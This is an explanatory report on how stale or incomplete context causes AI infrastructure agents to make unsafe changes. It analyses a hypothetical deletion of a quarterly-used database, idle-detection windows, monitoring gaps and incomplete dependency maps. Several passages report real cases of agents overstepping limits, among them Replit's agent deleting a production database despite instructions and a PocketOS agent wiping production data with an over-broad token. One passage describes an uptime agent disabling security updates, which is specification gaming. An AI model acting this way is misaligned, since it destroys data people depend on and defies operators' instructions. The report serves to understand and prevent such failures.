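# Stale Context as a Cause of Unsafe Infrastructure Changes by AI Agents

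## What an infrastructure agent knows and how that knowledge fails

An infrastructure agent is an AI model that uses tools to read and change servers, databases, networks or their configuration. It can restart a service, apply a new configuration or delete a database, often without a person watching each step. Some of the harm these agents do comes from acting on a false picture of the system. The picture may be out of date, lack something important, or combine facts from different moments. An action that would make sense if the picture were accurate then does damage.

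Anthropic's guide for developers, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, defines an agent as a language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. The model issues a tool call, the software around it runs the call and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next call. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies, lists an agent's attributes, which include a goal, such as keeping a server's downtime low, and the privileges to act on it. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

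Vendors already offer agents that can change infrastructure. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, made its DevOps Agent generally available in March. Since August, customers have been able to tell the agent to create or modify resources, according to AWS's *What's new*, but this ability is off by default. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) is a ready-made set of permissions for changes that a human operator has approved. The product is now called AWS Ops Agent. On December 2, according to AWS's *Document history*, its manual gained instructions for running a repair plan one stage at a time and rolling back the changes.

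### Tools, and the systems they reach

*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares the four ways engineers and agents work on a cloud: programming libraries, typed commands, infrastructure as code, and clicks in a web portal. All four end in calls to the provider's API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that retrieve, create, update or destroy a resource. A request to remove a database is as short as one to list the databases in an account.

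With infrastructure as code, an engineer writes a file describing the end state they want, and a tool works out the steps. Terraform, the most widely used of these tools, first shows a plan of the changes it would make and then applies them. To compare the file with what already exists, it keeps a record of the real resources it manages, called a state file, which HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* describes as a source of truth. But if someone changes a server by hand in the web portal, the state file won't match the server until Terraform next compares them. Engineers call this mismatch drift. AI agents also run Terraform, and OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes a case in which an agent's commands deleted a production database.

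Production means the live systems that serve real users. Most companies also keep a staging copy, where they can test changes and mistakes do little harm. Credentials enforce this separation, so it fails when they grant too much access. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that an agent working on a staging task at PocketOS, a software company, used an access token with permissions broad enough to delete the production database.

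### Why the agent has no live view

A model chooses its next step using only its context, which contains its instructions, any documents, and earlier tool results. Each tool result is an observation, which shows a resource as it was when the tool read it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent maintaining an online shop. The agent reads in a configuration file that shipping is free on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the edit. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order does not qualify, because the line in its context still has the old number. That line is stale, meaning it was once true of the system and no longer is. Liu and colleagues formally define stale content as content that no longer matches what a fresh read would return.

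Agents can also lose information during long tasks. When the context nears its size limit, many agents compress it, and the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. Some systems also clear old tool results. Anthropic recommends both techniques, but warns that summarizing too aggressively loses details whose importance becomes clear only later. For instance, a summary might keep the statement that a database is unused but drop the date of the measurement and the number of days it covered.

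Meanwhile other people and other agents go on changing the same system. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, describe the usual division of labour, in which one team repairs the network, another adjusts computing capacity and another sets security policy, and each sees only its own slice. Deleting a resource in one session can then remove something that another session depends on. (A dependency, here, is a service, job or person that needs a resource in order to work.)

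Li and colleagues give an example with two agents and one virtual machine, a rented computer that exists in software. Agent A has orders to destroy the machine permanently, while Agent B has orders to replace it by destroying and rebuilding it. If B destroys it first, A's request fails because the machine is gone, and A keeps retrying until B has built the replacement, which A then destroys. A's error message reports a conflict but doesn't show that anyone else has plans for the machine. Li and colleagues conclude that better reasoning will not close this gap, because a better model still reasons from whatever the system exposes to it. They have a stake in the argument because they are building a coordination layer, but they seem right on this point. Even a model that reasons well about its context and looks for more evidence cannot infer another team's intentions from an error code that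 contains no information about them.

### The database called billing-archive

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an infrastructure agent to cut its cloud bill. The agent finds a database named billing-archive. Monitoring data show no connections to it in the past 30 days, and a page on the company wiki lists it as retired. The agent deletes it. Some weeks later, the finance department's quarter-end job, which reads billing-archive only once every 91 days, fails.

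The agent was not careless by ordinary standards, since it had two pieces of evidence from unrelated sources and they agreed. A Cloud Native Computing Foundation account of a meeting of senior operations engineers in Bengaluru divides the knowledge behind any operational decision into four kinds: the code, the actual state of the infrastructure, the signals a running system gives off, and the operational knowledge in runbooks (written procedures), old discussions and people's heads. The agent had some knowledge of the last three kinds. It knew that the database existed and cost money, that nothing was connecting to it, and what the wiki page said. It had not looked at the code, where the quarter-end job's configuration names billing-archive. According to the same account, an agent with fragmented context tends to make plausible mistakes that survive review. A reviewer shown this agent's two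 pieces of evidence might well have approved the deletion.

Some cost-cutting agents could not have done this. AWS has a separate FinOps Agent for cloud spending. TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) reported in June that it recommends savings but does not change infrastructure. According to AWS's *Agent guardrail controls*, it can write only to the ticket tracker Jira and the chat service Slack. The invented agent is more like a general coding agent that somebody has given a cloud credential.

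The mistake is serious because it may be irreversible. If an agent restarts the wrong service or applies the wrong setting, someone can usually repair the damage, but deleting a database also deletes its data. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* warns that on Amazon's managed database service, nobody can cancel or revert a deletion once it begins, and that the service also deletes automated backups unless the caller asks to keep them. By default, the service takes a final snapshot from which an engineer can restore the database, but the caller can skip it with a single parameter. Snapshots and retained backups cost money until someone deletes them, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, so an agent told to cut the bill has a reason to keep neither.

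Databases that an engineer creates through the web console block deletion by default, though a single command turns that setting off. AWS support may be able to recover a deleted database for up to six days after the deletion request. Six days would probably not be enough for billing-archive. It is on a 91-day cycle and has been quiet for 30 days, so the next run could be as much as 61 days away, and nobody would have reason to notice the deletion before then.

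### Four faults in the picture

The agent believed that nobody used billing-archive. Here, "believed" means that the statement was in the agent's context, or the model inferred it from that context, and the deletion relied on it. Four faults could produce that belief, and they need different remedies.

A stale fact is one that has stopped being true. Nothing used billing-archive when the wiki page was written, but a year later a finance engineer pointed the quarter-end job at billing-archive without updating the page. The agent read the page correctly, and rereading it would have given the same wrong answer. In the online shop case, the configuration file was right and only the agent's copy was old, so rereading the file would have corrected the error.

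An incomplete picture can be entirely true and still lack the fact that matters. The count of zero connections to billing-archive was accurate, but it covered 30 days that did not include a quarter-end. The observation window is the past period over which someone measures a resource's use, and with a longer one the agent would have seen a connection.

An agent can also combine facts read at different moments into an inconsistent view, which, unlike a single stale fact, describes a state the system was never in. Suppose an engineer is moving the quarter-end job from an old scheduler to a new one. The agent lists the new scheduler's jobs just before the job is added there, then lists the old scheduler's jobs just after the engineer removes it. The agent finds the job in neither list, although at least one scheduler held it at every moment. The first list was out of date by the time the agent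 read the second, but each was accurate when read and both may be only seconds old, so neither looks suspicious on its own.

Finally, a fact can be current when the agent reads it and change before the agent acts. At 9:00 the agent sees no open connection to billing-archive, at 9:02 the quarter-end job connects, and at 9:03 the agent sends the delete request. Those three minutes are the check-to-action gap, the time between reading a fact and making the change that relies on it. The observation is stale by 9:03, but unlike the wiki page, it was right when the agent read it, so a better source would not have helped. Preventing the deletion would have required the agent to check again or the database to refuse the request.

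Real cases can combine these faults. The billing-archive story, as first told, involves both a stale wiki page and an incomplete count of connections, and each made the other more convincing.

An agent can also have an accurate picture and still do the wrong thing. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is tasked with maximising a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. Such an agent need not be mistaken about any fact to meet the letter of its goal in this way, which researchers call specification gaming. An agent can also disobey its instructions. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how the coding company Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database although he had told it to touch nothing. The equivalent for billing-archive would be an agent that read the quarter-end job's configuration, understood that finance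 needed the data, and deleted the database anyway because its instructions mentioned only the bill. One way to tell whether an inaccurate picture caused a deletion is to ask whether the agent would have left the database alone with the missing fact in its context. If not, fresher information would not have prevented the deletion.

### What agents add to an old problem

Systems change faster than the records of them, so engineers were deleting things based on outdated records long before AI agents existed. Ordinary automation can do the same damage. In the forum thread *Accidentally destroyed prod RDS via mis-configured Terraform*, an engineer asks how to recover a production database and learns that it can't be recovered without backups.

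Agents act faster than people. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. Agents also tend to have broad access, because organisations often grant permissions too widely when they set an agent up. A finance analyst with a wrong idea about billing-archive probably couldn't have deleted it.

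An agent also has no memory of why things were built. In many companies, only about three people have that knowledge, according to the engineers in Bengaluru who spoke to CNCF's author. A new employee lacks it too, but can ask around and picks it up over the years. An agent begins each task with whatever its context supplies. AWS now lets customers keep memory stores for its agent, which also records lessons from corrections to its past investigations. Such a store would have saved billing-archive only if somebody had recorded the quarter-end job in it, or if the agent had come across the job in earlier work.

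## Why a database in use can look idle

A database doesn't record which people and programs will need it in the future, so an agent has to infer whether billing-archive is unused from its connections, query counts, last access time, and processor load. These measure past activity, but the harm from deleting a database depends on future need. A database can show no activity on any of these measures and still have an owner who will need it later.

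### What each signal leaves out

The usual test for idleness is the connection count, which is the number of sessions that programs hold open with the database. It works well for users who connect every hour or every day, but a rule that averages the count can miss even them. *Idle RDS Instance*, a rule from the security vendor Trend Micro, treats a database on Amazon RDS (Amazon's managed database service) as idle if it averages fewer than one connection over seven days and has low disk activity. If a job opens 20 connections for an hour every night, the average is 20/24, or 0.83, so the database meets the connection condition despite being used nightly. *AWS RDS Instance is idle*, a rule from another vendor, Cloudaware, also requires the maximum to be zero, which is much safer because a short burst still shows up in a maximum.

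Counting queries has an advantage over counting connections, since a forgotten program can hold a connection open for months without sending a query. But the count includes only the queries that reach the database being checked. Many applications put a cache, a fast store of recent answers, in front of the database, which then receives only the requests the cache can't answer. Others send their reads to a replica, a second copy that follows the primary database. If finance ran its quarter-end job against a replica of billing-archive, the primary would record no query from the job even on the day it ran, so a longer observation window would not help. If someone then deleted the primary, the replica would at best stop receiving updates.

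A last-access date is more informative than a count of connections over a fixed window because it has no cut-off. Someone who sees "last connection 61 days ago" has a reason to ask what happened that day, whereas a 30-day count would show only zero. However, almost any access can reset the date, including a nightly backup or an agent inspecting the database. Some systems keep the record only since the last restart, so a blank date on them is weak evidence that the database is unused.

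Processor load is the weakest signal. Background maintenance keeps it above zero, so a rule needs a threshold, and a rare job can leave the load below that threshold. Cloudaware's rule uses an average of 5% over 30 days. If the quarter-end job ran during that period and kept the processor at full load for two hours, it would raise the average by 2/720, or about 0.3 percentage points, although the same rule's connection test would detect the job. Google Cloud's *Identify idle Cloud SQL instances* lists maximum values for processor, memory and disk operations, so a two-hour peak would remain visible.

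Deleting a standby copy or a legal archive can be a mistake even when all four signals are accurate. A standby database exists to take over when the main one fails, so it goes unused in a year without failures. A company may have to keep old invoices for years in case an auditor or a court asks for them. In both cases, the mistake is to assume that nobody needs the database because nobody is using it. Traffic data can't show whether it is needed. Google Cloud warns that an instance may be idle on purpose.

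### The rules that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft apply

AWS has published more than one rule for identifying idle RDS databases. The older one, a Trusted Advisor check, flags a database that has had no connection in the past 7 days, and its report includes the number of days since the last connection. AWS's *Cost optimization* now labels it a legacy check, and AWS recommends a newer check in its place.

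Compute Optimizer, AWS's tool for finding waste, looks back 14 days by default. According to AWS's *How to optimize Amazon RDS and Amazon Aurora database costs/performance*, customers can extend this to 32 days, to capture monthly cycles, or to 93. Only the 93-day window, the one longer than a quarter, costs extra. The tool covers MySQL and PostgreSQL databases. It does not flag read replicas or databases in a secondary cluster of a global Aurora database, which excludes some standby copies. For Aurora, Amazon's own database engine, it also requires low processor use and little reading or writing before it flags a database.

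In June, AWS (2026) extended idle detection to six more kinds of resource and told customers that they could set the lookback period to suit their workloads. A longer AWS post on the launch gives 14 days for every database and cache among them, because AWS says this covers two weekly business cycles and is "sufficient for most database, cache, and inference workloads". WorkSpaces, its rented desktops, get 63 days so that the tool does not flag one used for monthly close, payroll or quarterly work. The difference is strange, because an accountant who does the quarterly close from a rented desktop presumably connects to a database too. Even 63 days is too short to cover quarterly work, since a quarter lasts about 90 days.

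Google Cloud looks for idle Cloud SQL instances by analysing the last 30 days of activity, and it refreshes its recommendations every 24 hours. It considers only primary instances older than 30 days, not read replicas. It flags an instance as idle when activity falls below a threshold, which it does not specify.

Microsoft's rules differ by product. *Cost recommendations*, the list behind its Azure Advisor service, suggests lowering the capacity of Cosmos DB containers (roughly, tables) with no activity in 30 days, or deleting them if the customer has no plans for them. It suggests stopping Data Explorer clusters with no user activity, and deleting only those that have been stopped for at least 60 days. For a MySQL server with low use over 7 days, it recommends halving the computing power, which doesn't affect the data. The list has no idle rule for Azure SQL Database.

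These rules only produce recommendations, and AWS begins its own by telling the customer to verify whether they need the database. A person would ask around, but an agent told to cut the bill and allowed to delete databases may treat the recommendation as enough reason to delete. If the agent does try to verify, it needs evidence other than the traffic data behind the recommendation, because rechecking the same 14 days of connections adds no information.

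### How often a window misses a real user

Suppose a job runs every T days and an agent checks the past W days of activity, where W is shorter than T. If the agent checks at a random moment, the time since the last run is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T days. The agent misses the job if that time is longer than W, so the chance of a miss is 1 − W/T. For the quarter-end job, T is 91, so a 30-day window has a 67% chance of missing it and a 7-day window has a 92% chance.

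| Window | Where it applies | Chance of missing a 91-day job |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | AWS Trusted Advisor, RDS (legacy check) | 92% |
| 14 days | AWS Compute Optimizer, RDS and Aurora default | 85% |
| 30 days | Google Cloud SQL; Microsoft Azure Cosmos DB | 67% |
| 32 days | AWS Compute Optimizer, optional | 65% |
| 63 days | AWS Compute Optimizer, WorkSpaces only | 31% |
| 93 days | AWS Compute Optimizer, optional | 0% |

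The zero in the last row has almost no margin. When October 1 is a Monday, a job that runs on the fifth working day of each quarter runs on October 5 and, with New Year's Day off, next on January 8, 95 days later. On the last day or so before the January run, a 93-day window is empty. A 93-day window would miss a yearly job about three times in four.

The formula also assumes a single check, which understates the risk of a wrong flag. Google Cloud refreshes its list daily. If an agent acted on every refresh, a 30-day rule would flag billing-archive 30 days after each quarterly run and keep flagging it for the next 61 days. The chance of wrongly flagging the database at some point in the quarter would then be 100%.

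Some users have no schedule, such as an auditor who might ask for old invoices four times a year. If uses arrive independently at an average rate of r per day, and a window of W days is divided into n short slices, each slice has a chance rW/n of containing a use. The chance that all the slices are empty is (1 − rW/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rW) as the slices get shorter. With r = 1/91, a 30-day window misses the auditor 72% of the time. A 93-day window reliably catches a job that runs every 91 days, but it still misses the auditor 36% of the time. The window would have to be about 273 days long to reduce that chance to 5%. Real requests probably come in clusters, such as several in one audit and then none for a year, which makes long gaps more common than they would be if requests were independent.

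The share of flagged databases that are still in use matters to someone reviewing the agent's list. Suppose a company has 50 unused databases and 20 that a job reads once a quarter. A 30-day rule flags all 50 unused databases and, on average, 67% of the other 20, or about 13. That means about 13 of the 63 flagged databases (21%) are in use. With a 7-day rule, about 18 of 68 (27%) are in use.

These are averages over the quarter, and individual days can differ from them. Quarter-end jobs tend to run in the same week because they follow the same calendar. If all 20 run on the same day, a 30-day rule flags none of them for the next 30 days, then all 20 for the 61 days after that. On those 61 days, 29% of the 70 entries on the list are live. A company that tested the rule shortly after quarter-end would see no mistakes.

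The proportion also depends on how many unused databases there are. Suppose the company deletes the 50 unused databases and manages to keep the 20 live ones. Nearly all the databases on the rule's next list will be in use, and the rest will have fallen out of use since the deletion. The same rule will be much less accurate than before. For an agent that runs every week, early successes are therefore poor evidence that later recommendations are correct.

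### "No data" and "zero use"

All of this assumes that the monitoring worked. A reading of zero means that something measured the database throughout the period and recorded no use, whereas no data means that nothing was measuring or that the measurements never reached the agent. The collecting program may have crashed, an engineer may have renamed the database so that its readings now appear under another name, or the agent's credential may not allow it to see the readings.

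Software can easily turn missing data into a reading of zero. The sum of an empty list is 0, and some dashboards draw a gap as a line along the bottom of the chart. A search for hours with at least one connection returns an empty result whether nobody connected or the monitoring was off, and a model with that result in its context may well write "no connections in the past 30 days". If the collector for billing-archive had stopped after the first 5 of those 30 days, the agent would have only a 5-day window, which misses the quarter-end job about 95% of the time.

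A simple precaution is to count the readings before adding them up. One reading a minute for 30 days makes 43,200, so if far fewer exist, the result should be "unknown". Cloudaware's *Instance is idle* rule for Google's Cloud SQL similarly returns "undetermined" when the 30-day averages are missing, and it does not apply to instances less than 30 days old, because their history is too short to judge.

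A broken monitor can report zero usage for a database in use, and counting the readings won't reveal the error. Such a fault shut people out of Gmail, YouTube and other Google services for 47 minutes on December 14, 2020, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*. It was in the automated system that sets storage quotas for the User ID Service, which holds the identifier of every Google account. Engineers had registered the service with a new quota system in October, but parts of the old one stayed in place and misreported its usage, according to IT World Canada. *Google explains the cause of the recent YouTube, Gmail outage* quotes the company's report that these parts gave the usage as 0. A grace period delayed the effects, but when it expired, the automation cut the quota and the account database could no longer accept writes. Google had safety checks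 against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover a reported load of zero for a single service.

This case involved no AI and no deletion, but the automation inferred, like the agent in the billing-archive example, that a service with no measured use was not needed. Google's users depended on that service whenever they logged in. A plausibility check would have stopped the automation, because a login service that shows no load is far more likely to have a broken meter than no users. But zero is a plausible reading for a quiet database like billing-archive, so the meter needs a test. An agent could open a connection and see whether the connection count goes up.

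### What Meta and Google require before automatic removal

Two large companies have described systems that remove unused data or code automatically, and both require more evidence than a period of inactivity. Meta's is called SCARF, short for Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework. According to Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023), it removed 12.8 million data types, such as database tables, from 21 storage systems in one year. For each one, SCARF searches the company's code for anything that appears to query the data and counts reads in production. If either check finds a use, SCARF does not delete the data unless an engineer overrides the finding. If neither does, it notifies the responsible team, blocks access for a period, and then deletes the data without waiting for the team to reply.

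The code search can find references that a traffic window misses, because it doesn't depend on whether the code has run lately. Even a reference in an old debugging script that nobody uses will block a deletion. SCARF would therefore probably not have deleted billing-archive, since the quarter-end job's configuration names it, provided that configuration is in code that Meta's tools can search. The drawback is that some dead data stays until the dead code that mentions it is removed. Meta has a companion system for removing dead code.

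The read counts exclude backup traffic because a nightly backup reads every table and would make all of them look used. But someone can misjudge which traffic to exclude. If they grouped the finance department's reporting machines with the backup machines, the counts would omit the quarter-end job even on the day it ran.

Meta also treats missing data differently than Cloudaware does. In Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023), an asset with no metrics available counts as ready for automatic deletion. That is reasonable only if the measurements cover every way of using the asset, and Meta concedes that covering every type of usage is difficult. The two checks partly protect each other, because a reference in the code still blocks the deletion if a read counter fails. But a table in use could still be deleted if no code names it directly and the counters don't include its readers.

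Meta has had a roughly similar problem with code. Programs sometimes build the name of what they call at run time, so the full name appears nowhere in the source code. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) reports that such references have led SCARF to delete code wrongly, and that some of the deletions reached production. SCARF now also runs a plain text search as a fallback, partly to protect MySQL tables that programs in other languages mention by name. Meta's engineers have also found rare cases in which SCARF detected no usage of data that was in use. Meta gives no rate for these mistakes.

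Meta is also sometimes willing to give up rarely used code. For a feature built for a large event held once every few years, it concludes that rebuilding the feature each time is usually better than maintaining code that sits unused in between. That may be sensible for code, but it doesn't apply to billing-archive, because a finance department can't rebuild its old invoices.

Google's system, Sensenmann, removes only code. Norman (2023), an engineer at Google, writes that it combines a map of which programs depend on which libraries with a log of every run of an internal program. If a program hasn't run for a long time, Sensenmann proposes deleting it and any libraries that nothing else needs, and engineers review the proposal. Test runs don't count as use, for much the same reason that Meta ignores backups. By 2023 Sensenmann was submitting more than 1,000 proposals a week and had deleted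 nearly 5% of Google's C++ code.

The program in Norman's worked example, which is only an illustration, was last used over a year ago, whereas AWS suggests that a customer consider a snapshot and deletion after 14 days. Engineers can restore deleted code from the version history, so Google can tolerate more mistakes than the owner of a database can. Even so, Google appears to wait longer, and it has a person look at each proposal.

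Norman also says that some programs run in places from which Google gets no log signal. For those, "never ran" means "no data", so engineers put them on a blocklist that Sensenmann follows. A "keep for quarter-end" tag would protect billing-archive in the same way, if somebody added it and the deletion software checked for it. A similar safeguard failed at Microsoft in March 2021. Staff had marked a cryptographic key "retain" to support a complicated migration, so that an automated system would not remove it as unused. According to the preliminary analysis in Microsoft's *Notification*, a bug made the system ignore the mark and remove the key, and people had trouble signing in to Teams, Exchange and other Microsoft services.

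There is little public evidence on these systems. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), the conference paper on SCARF, found little earlier research on removing dead code at industrial scale, and what Meta and Google have published was written by the people who built the tools. They report large volumes of deletions but no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those 12.8 million data types were still used once a quarter.

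## Missing links in dependency maps

Usage counts can show that something connected to billing-archive, but not which team needs the data. A dependency map can show this because it records which parts of a system depend on which others, usually as a graph with a node for each service, job or database and a link from each node to the ones it uses. One link, from finance's quarter-end job to the database, would have been enough to save billing-archive. With that link in its context, the agent could have asked finance, even after 30 days without traffic.

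In a large system, software assembles these maps from several kinds of records, and each can omit the quarter-end job for a different reason.

### How software finds the links

Declared configuration is the set of files in which engineers describe what should run. The mapping software lists every resource in the files as a node and looks for references between them. If an invoicing service's settings contain the address of billing-archive, the map gets a link between the two. Like Meta's code search, this method finds programs that rarely use the database as easily as those that use it constantly. But it can miss the quarter-end job's link to the database if somebody created the job by hand in the web console, or if the job fetches the database's address from a password store when it starts. Configuration may also miss retries, fallbacks and background jobs, according to *Evaluating Asynchronous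 Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025), which examines a demonstration online shop.

Code search, which Meta's SCARF uses, looks for the database's name or address and attributes each match to the service that owns the file. It can miss names that programs assemble at run time, as the quarter-end job might by joining "billing-" to a suffix from a settings table. It also misses anything it can't read, such as an accountant's spreadsheet with a live database connection or an outside auditor's programs. And a match may be on a path that no request takes. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that source code shows which paths are possible but not which one a particular request followed.

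Request tracing maps dependencies by recording the calls that services make as they run. When a request enters the system, tracing software gives it an identifier. Each service that works on the request passes the identifier along with its next call and records a span, which is a timed entry with the service's name and a pointer to its parent, the span that caused it. A collector gathers the spans. The software then links each parent span's service to the child span's service and discards duplicate links.

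The chain breaks wherever a program fails to pass the identifier on. If a web service queues a task for a worker to pick up later and the queued message doesn't include the identifier, the worker's calls look like a new request, and the map doesn't connect them to the web service. A batch job can be harder to see. The quarter-end job starts on a timer, so it has no earlier request to join, and it records no spans unless someone has added tracing code to it. The caller's software usually records a database query, so good tracing elsewhere in the company doesn't reveal the job's queries.

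Network flow logs can be collected without changing the programs. Each record gives the source and destination addresses, a time and an amount of data. The mapping software looks up which service held each address at that moment and adds a link between the two services. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a variant that reads network events inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and matches them to running processes. In three minutes it recovered all 20 services and 32 links of a test system. However, the researchers had written that system themselves and sent traffic to every service at a fixed rate. They say they have no evidence about rarely used paths.

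A flow log identifies machines, which may not be enough to identify users. If ten jobs reach billing-archive through a shared connection pool, the log shows only the pool. The database's login history may not distinguish the jobs either, because jobs often share credentials. For example, if the quarter-end job and a sales dashboard both log in as "reporting" and the dashboard moves to another database, an agent might conclude that nobody needs the account any more. A user in another cloud account or company may appear only as a gateway's address.

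Ownership records, such as tags and service catalogues, can supply the name of a team, but people have to fill them in. In its advice on tagging resources for its own agent, AWS describes missing tags as the dominant source of signal loss. If half of a service's resources are tagged "orders" and the other half "orders-api", the map shows two services. AWS also advises against naming individuals as owners, because people change roles. Even an accurate owner tag doesn't list the people who use a resource. Billing-archive, for example, might belong to a platform team that doesn't know finance reads it.

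### What sampling leaves out

Tracing every request in a busy system produces so much data that companies usually keep only a sample. *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, tests a sampling method at a rate of 1%. Suppose the tracing software keeps each request with probability s, independently of the others. It misses any one request with probability 1 − s, so it misses all n requests from a user with probability (1 − s)^n. If s is 1% and the user makes 50 requests, that probability is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

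| Requests by one user | Chance of never appearing, 0.1% sampled | 1% sampled | 10% sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 50 | 95% | 60.5% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 74% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Here n counts requests, not database queries. Many samplers decide once, at the start of a request, whether to record everything that follows from it. The quarter-end job might send 10,000 queries in a run, but if the whole run counts as one request, n is 1 and the run has a 99% chance of going unrecorded. At four runs a year, the job would need about 75 years to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If the map also uses only the past 30 days of traces, the chance that it includes the job at a random moment is about 1 in 300.

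Real samplers can miss more than the formula predicts. Some limit the number of traces they record in a given period, so if all the quarter-end jobs run on the same day, the limit may exclude most of them. Sampling rates can also differ between services, and a service with a rate of zero never appears, however many requests it makes.

A sampler could also do better if it chose traces after seeing them. Yang and colleagues' Gleaner groups finished traces partly by the links they contain, and a similar method could keep at least one trace of every rare kind. But Gleaner is meant to help find the causes of failures, and its 1% sample gave more accurate results for that purpose than the full data. Discarding most ordinary traffic may help someone find a fault, but it may also remove the only record of a user of a database that someone is considering deleting.

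### How incomplete real maps are

Much of the public evidence comes from Meta and Alibaba, which run their products as microservices, small programs that call one another over the network. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) describes the two companies' traces as the only open collections, with 18,500 active services in Meta's and more than 17,000 in Alibaba's.

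*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) examined 22 months of records and found that the number of services kept growing and that engineers deployed and retired some every day. A map of a system like this starts going out of date the day it is made. Meta's traces are also incomplete by design. Teams can attach a separate sampling policy to any service, so a trace can start partway through a request, missing the earlier services, or stop before the request finishes. When a branch stops early, Meta's software infers the next service from the caller's record, but it can't always name that service.

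Alibaba's traces have unintended gaps. Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024), in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, found that 35% of the traces from 2021 and 11% of those from 2022 lacked at least one call from the middle of a chain. They could detect these gaps because Alibaba numbers each call by its position. If calls 0.2 and 0.2.1.1 are on record, call 0.2.1 must have happened too. They used such clues to repair many traces, which raised the share with complete connections from 58% to 84% in the 2021 data and from 86% to 99% in the 2022 data.

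But the numbering can't reveal a missing call at the end of a chain, where database queries usually come. Calls between services also leave two records in Alibaba's data, one from each side, while a database query leaves only one. Losing a single record can therefore hide the fact that a service uses a database, with no sign that anything is missing. The 35% and 11% figures don't include such losses.

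Even if every call were recorded, some links would be based on very little traffic. *Complexity at Scale* (2025) reports that in two weeks of Alibaba data, the busiest microservice received 6.9 billion calls and the quietest received one. It also found that Alibaba's services appear and disappear daily on a scale similar to Meta's, and that their runtime dependencies differ from the static view.

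Dang and colleagues give more recent figures from the company behind TikTok. In a July 2025 snapshot, 673 of 1,133 services (59%) had at least one break in tracing. A single break was enough for a service to count, so 59% is not the share of links that were missing. They also inspected 1,088 calls with no apparent origin. Only about 16% were parts of a request that had lost its identifier, while more than half had no user request behind them or were separate on purpose, as a timed job would be. Treating every such call as a fault would therefore be wrong in most cases, but ignoring them all would leave jobs like finance's off the map.

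Dang and colleagues built an AI system, Backstitch, that finds these breaks and repairs the code. Over 112 days, the share of monitored calls with a break that needed fixing fell from 20% to 8.6%, even as the number of monitored services grew by 14%. So companies can improve their maps considerably. However, the measurement covers only calls that appeared in the company's metrics, so it would miss a job that reports none.

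Dependency maps of small systems also miss links. In *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models*, maps of the demonstration shop contained between 22 and 30 links per run, with a median of 23. A typical run therefore missed at least seven links that the fullest run contained. The study did not keep a hand-checked map for comparison, so the true number could be higher than 30.

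None of these studies measures what share of a production database's real users a map omits, which an agent would need to know before a deletion. Measuring this would require a complete list of users, which would make the map largely unnecessary.

### What an absent link is worth

A link to a resource is good evidence that the resource is in use, because a map normally shows one only when some program has called the resource or contains a reference to it. But Lightstep, a tracing vendor, warns that missing spans can make its map show a link between services that have no direct relationship. A link may also be left over from a job that has since moved. These errors might lead an agent to keep a database it could have deleted, which wastes money but doesn't destroy any data.

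When a dependency map shows no link to a database, either the database has no users or the map has missed one. The missing link is stronger evidence that the database is unused if the map rarely misses real users. Suppose that out of 100 databases like billing-archive, 70 are unused and 30 have one user each, and that each user has a 60% chance of not appearing in the map. The map then shows no link for the 70 unused databases and for 18 of the others. An agent that finds no link should be about 80% confident that the database is unused (70 out of 88), up from 70% before it looked. If the 30 users are all quarterly jobs with a 99% chance of not appearing in the map, its confidence should rise only from 70% to 70.2%.

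Checking more sources doesn't always reveal a missing link, because the same user can be missing from several of them. Suppose an outside auditor reads billing-archive from the auditor's own cloud account. The company's repositories don't contain the auditor's code, the company's configuration files don't list the auditor's jobs, and the company's collector receives no spans from those jobs. An agent that searched all three and found no link might treat the results as independent confirmation that none exists, when all three lack the link because the auditor's jobs run outside the company's systems.

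A missing entry is much stronger evidence that no dependency exists when access depends on the record. If billing-archive accepts connections only from accounts on a permission list, a program without one of those accounts cannot be using it, and an empty list would nearly prove that nothing currently uses it. But real lists are rarely empty, and any number of programs can share an account such as "reporting".

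### The maps that operations agents use

AWS's *What is a DevOps Agent Topology?* describes how AWS Ops Agent, then called DevOps Agent, builds its map. The agent lists everything that customers deployed through CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code tool, and finds other resources by their tags. It then connects resources to the code that deployed them and adds relationships from monitoring tools. An untagged database created in the web console could therefore be missing from the map. The agent can look at resources outside the map, but it would need a reason to.

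The agent also keeps a summary of the system, which AWS's *Learned Skills* describes as covering the request paths central to the application. This summary may well omit a job that runs four times a year. The agent's history of past alarms is even less likely to help, because the agent deletes entries that go two weeks without an update, according to AWS's *DevOps Agent Memories*. If the quarter-end job failed in October and set off an alarm, that entry could be gone by November.

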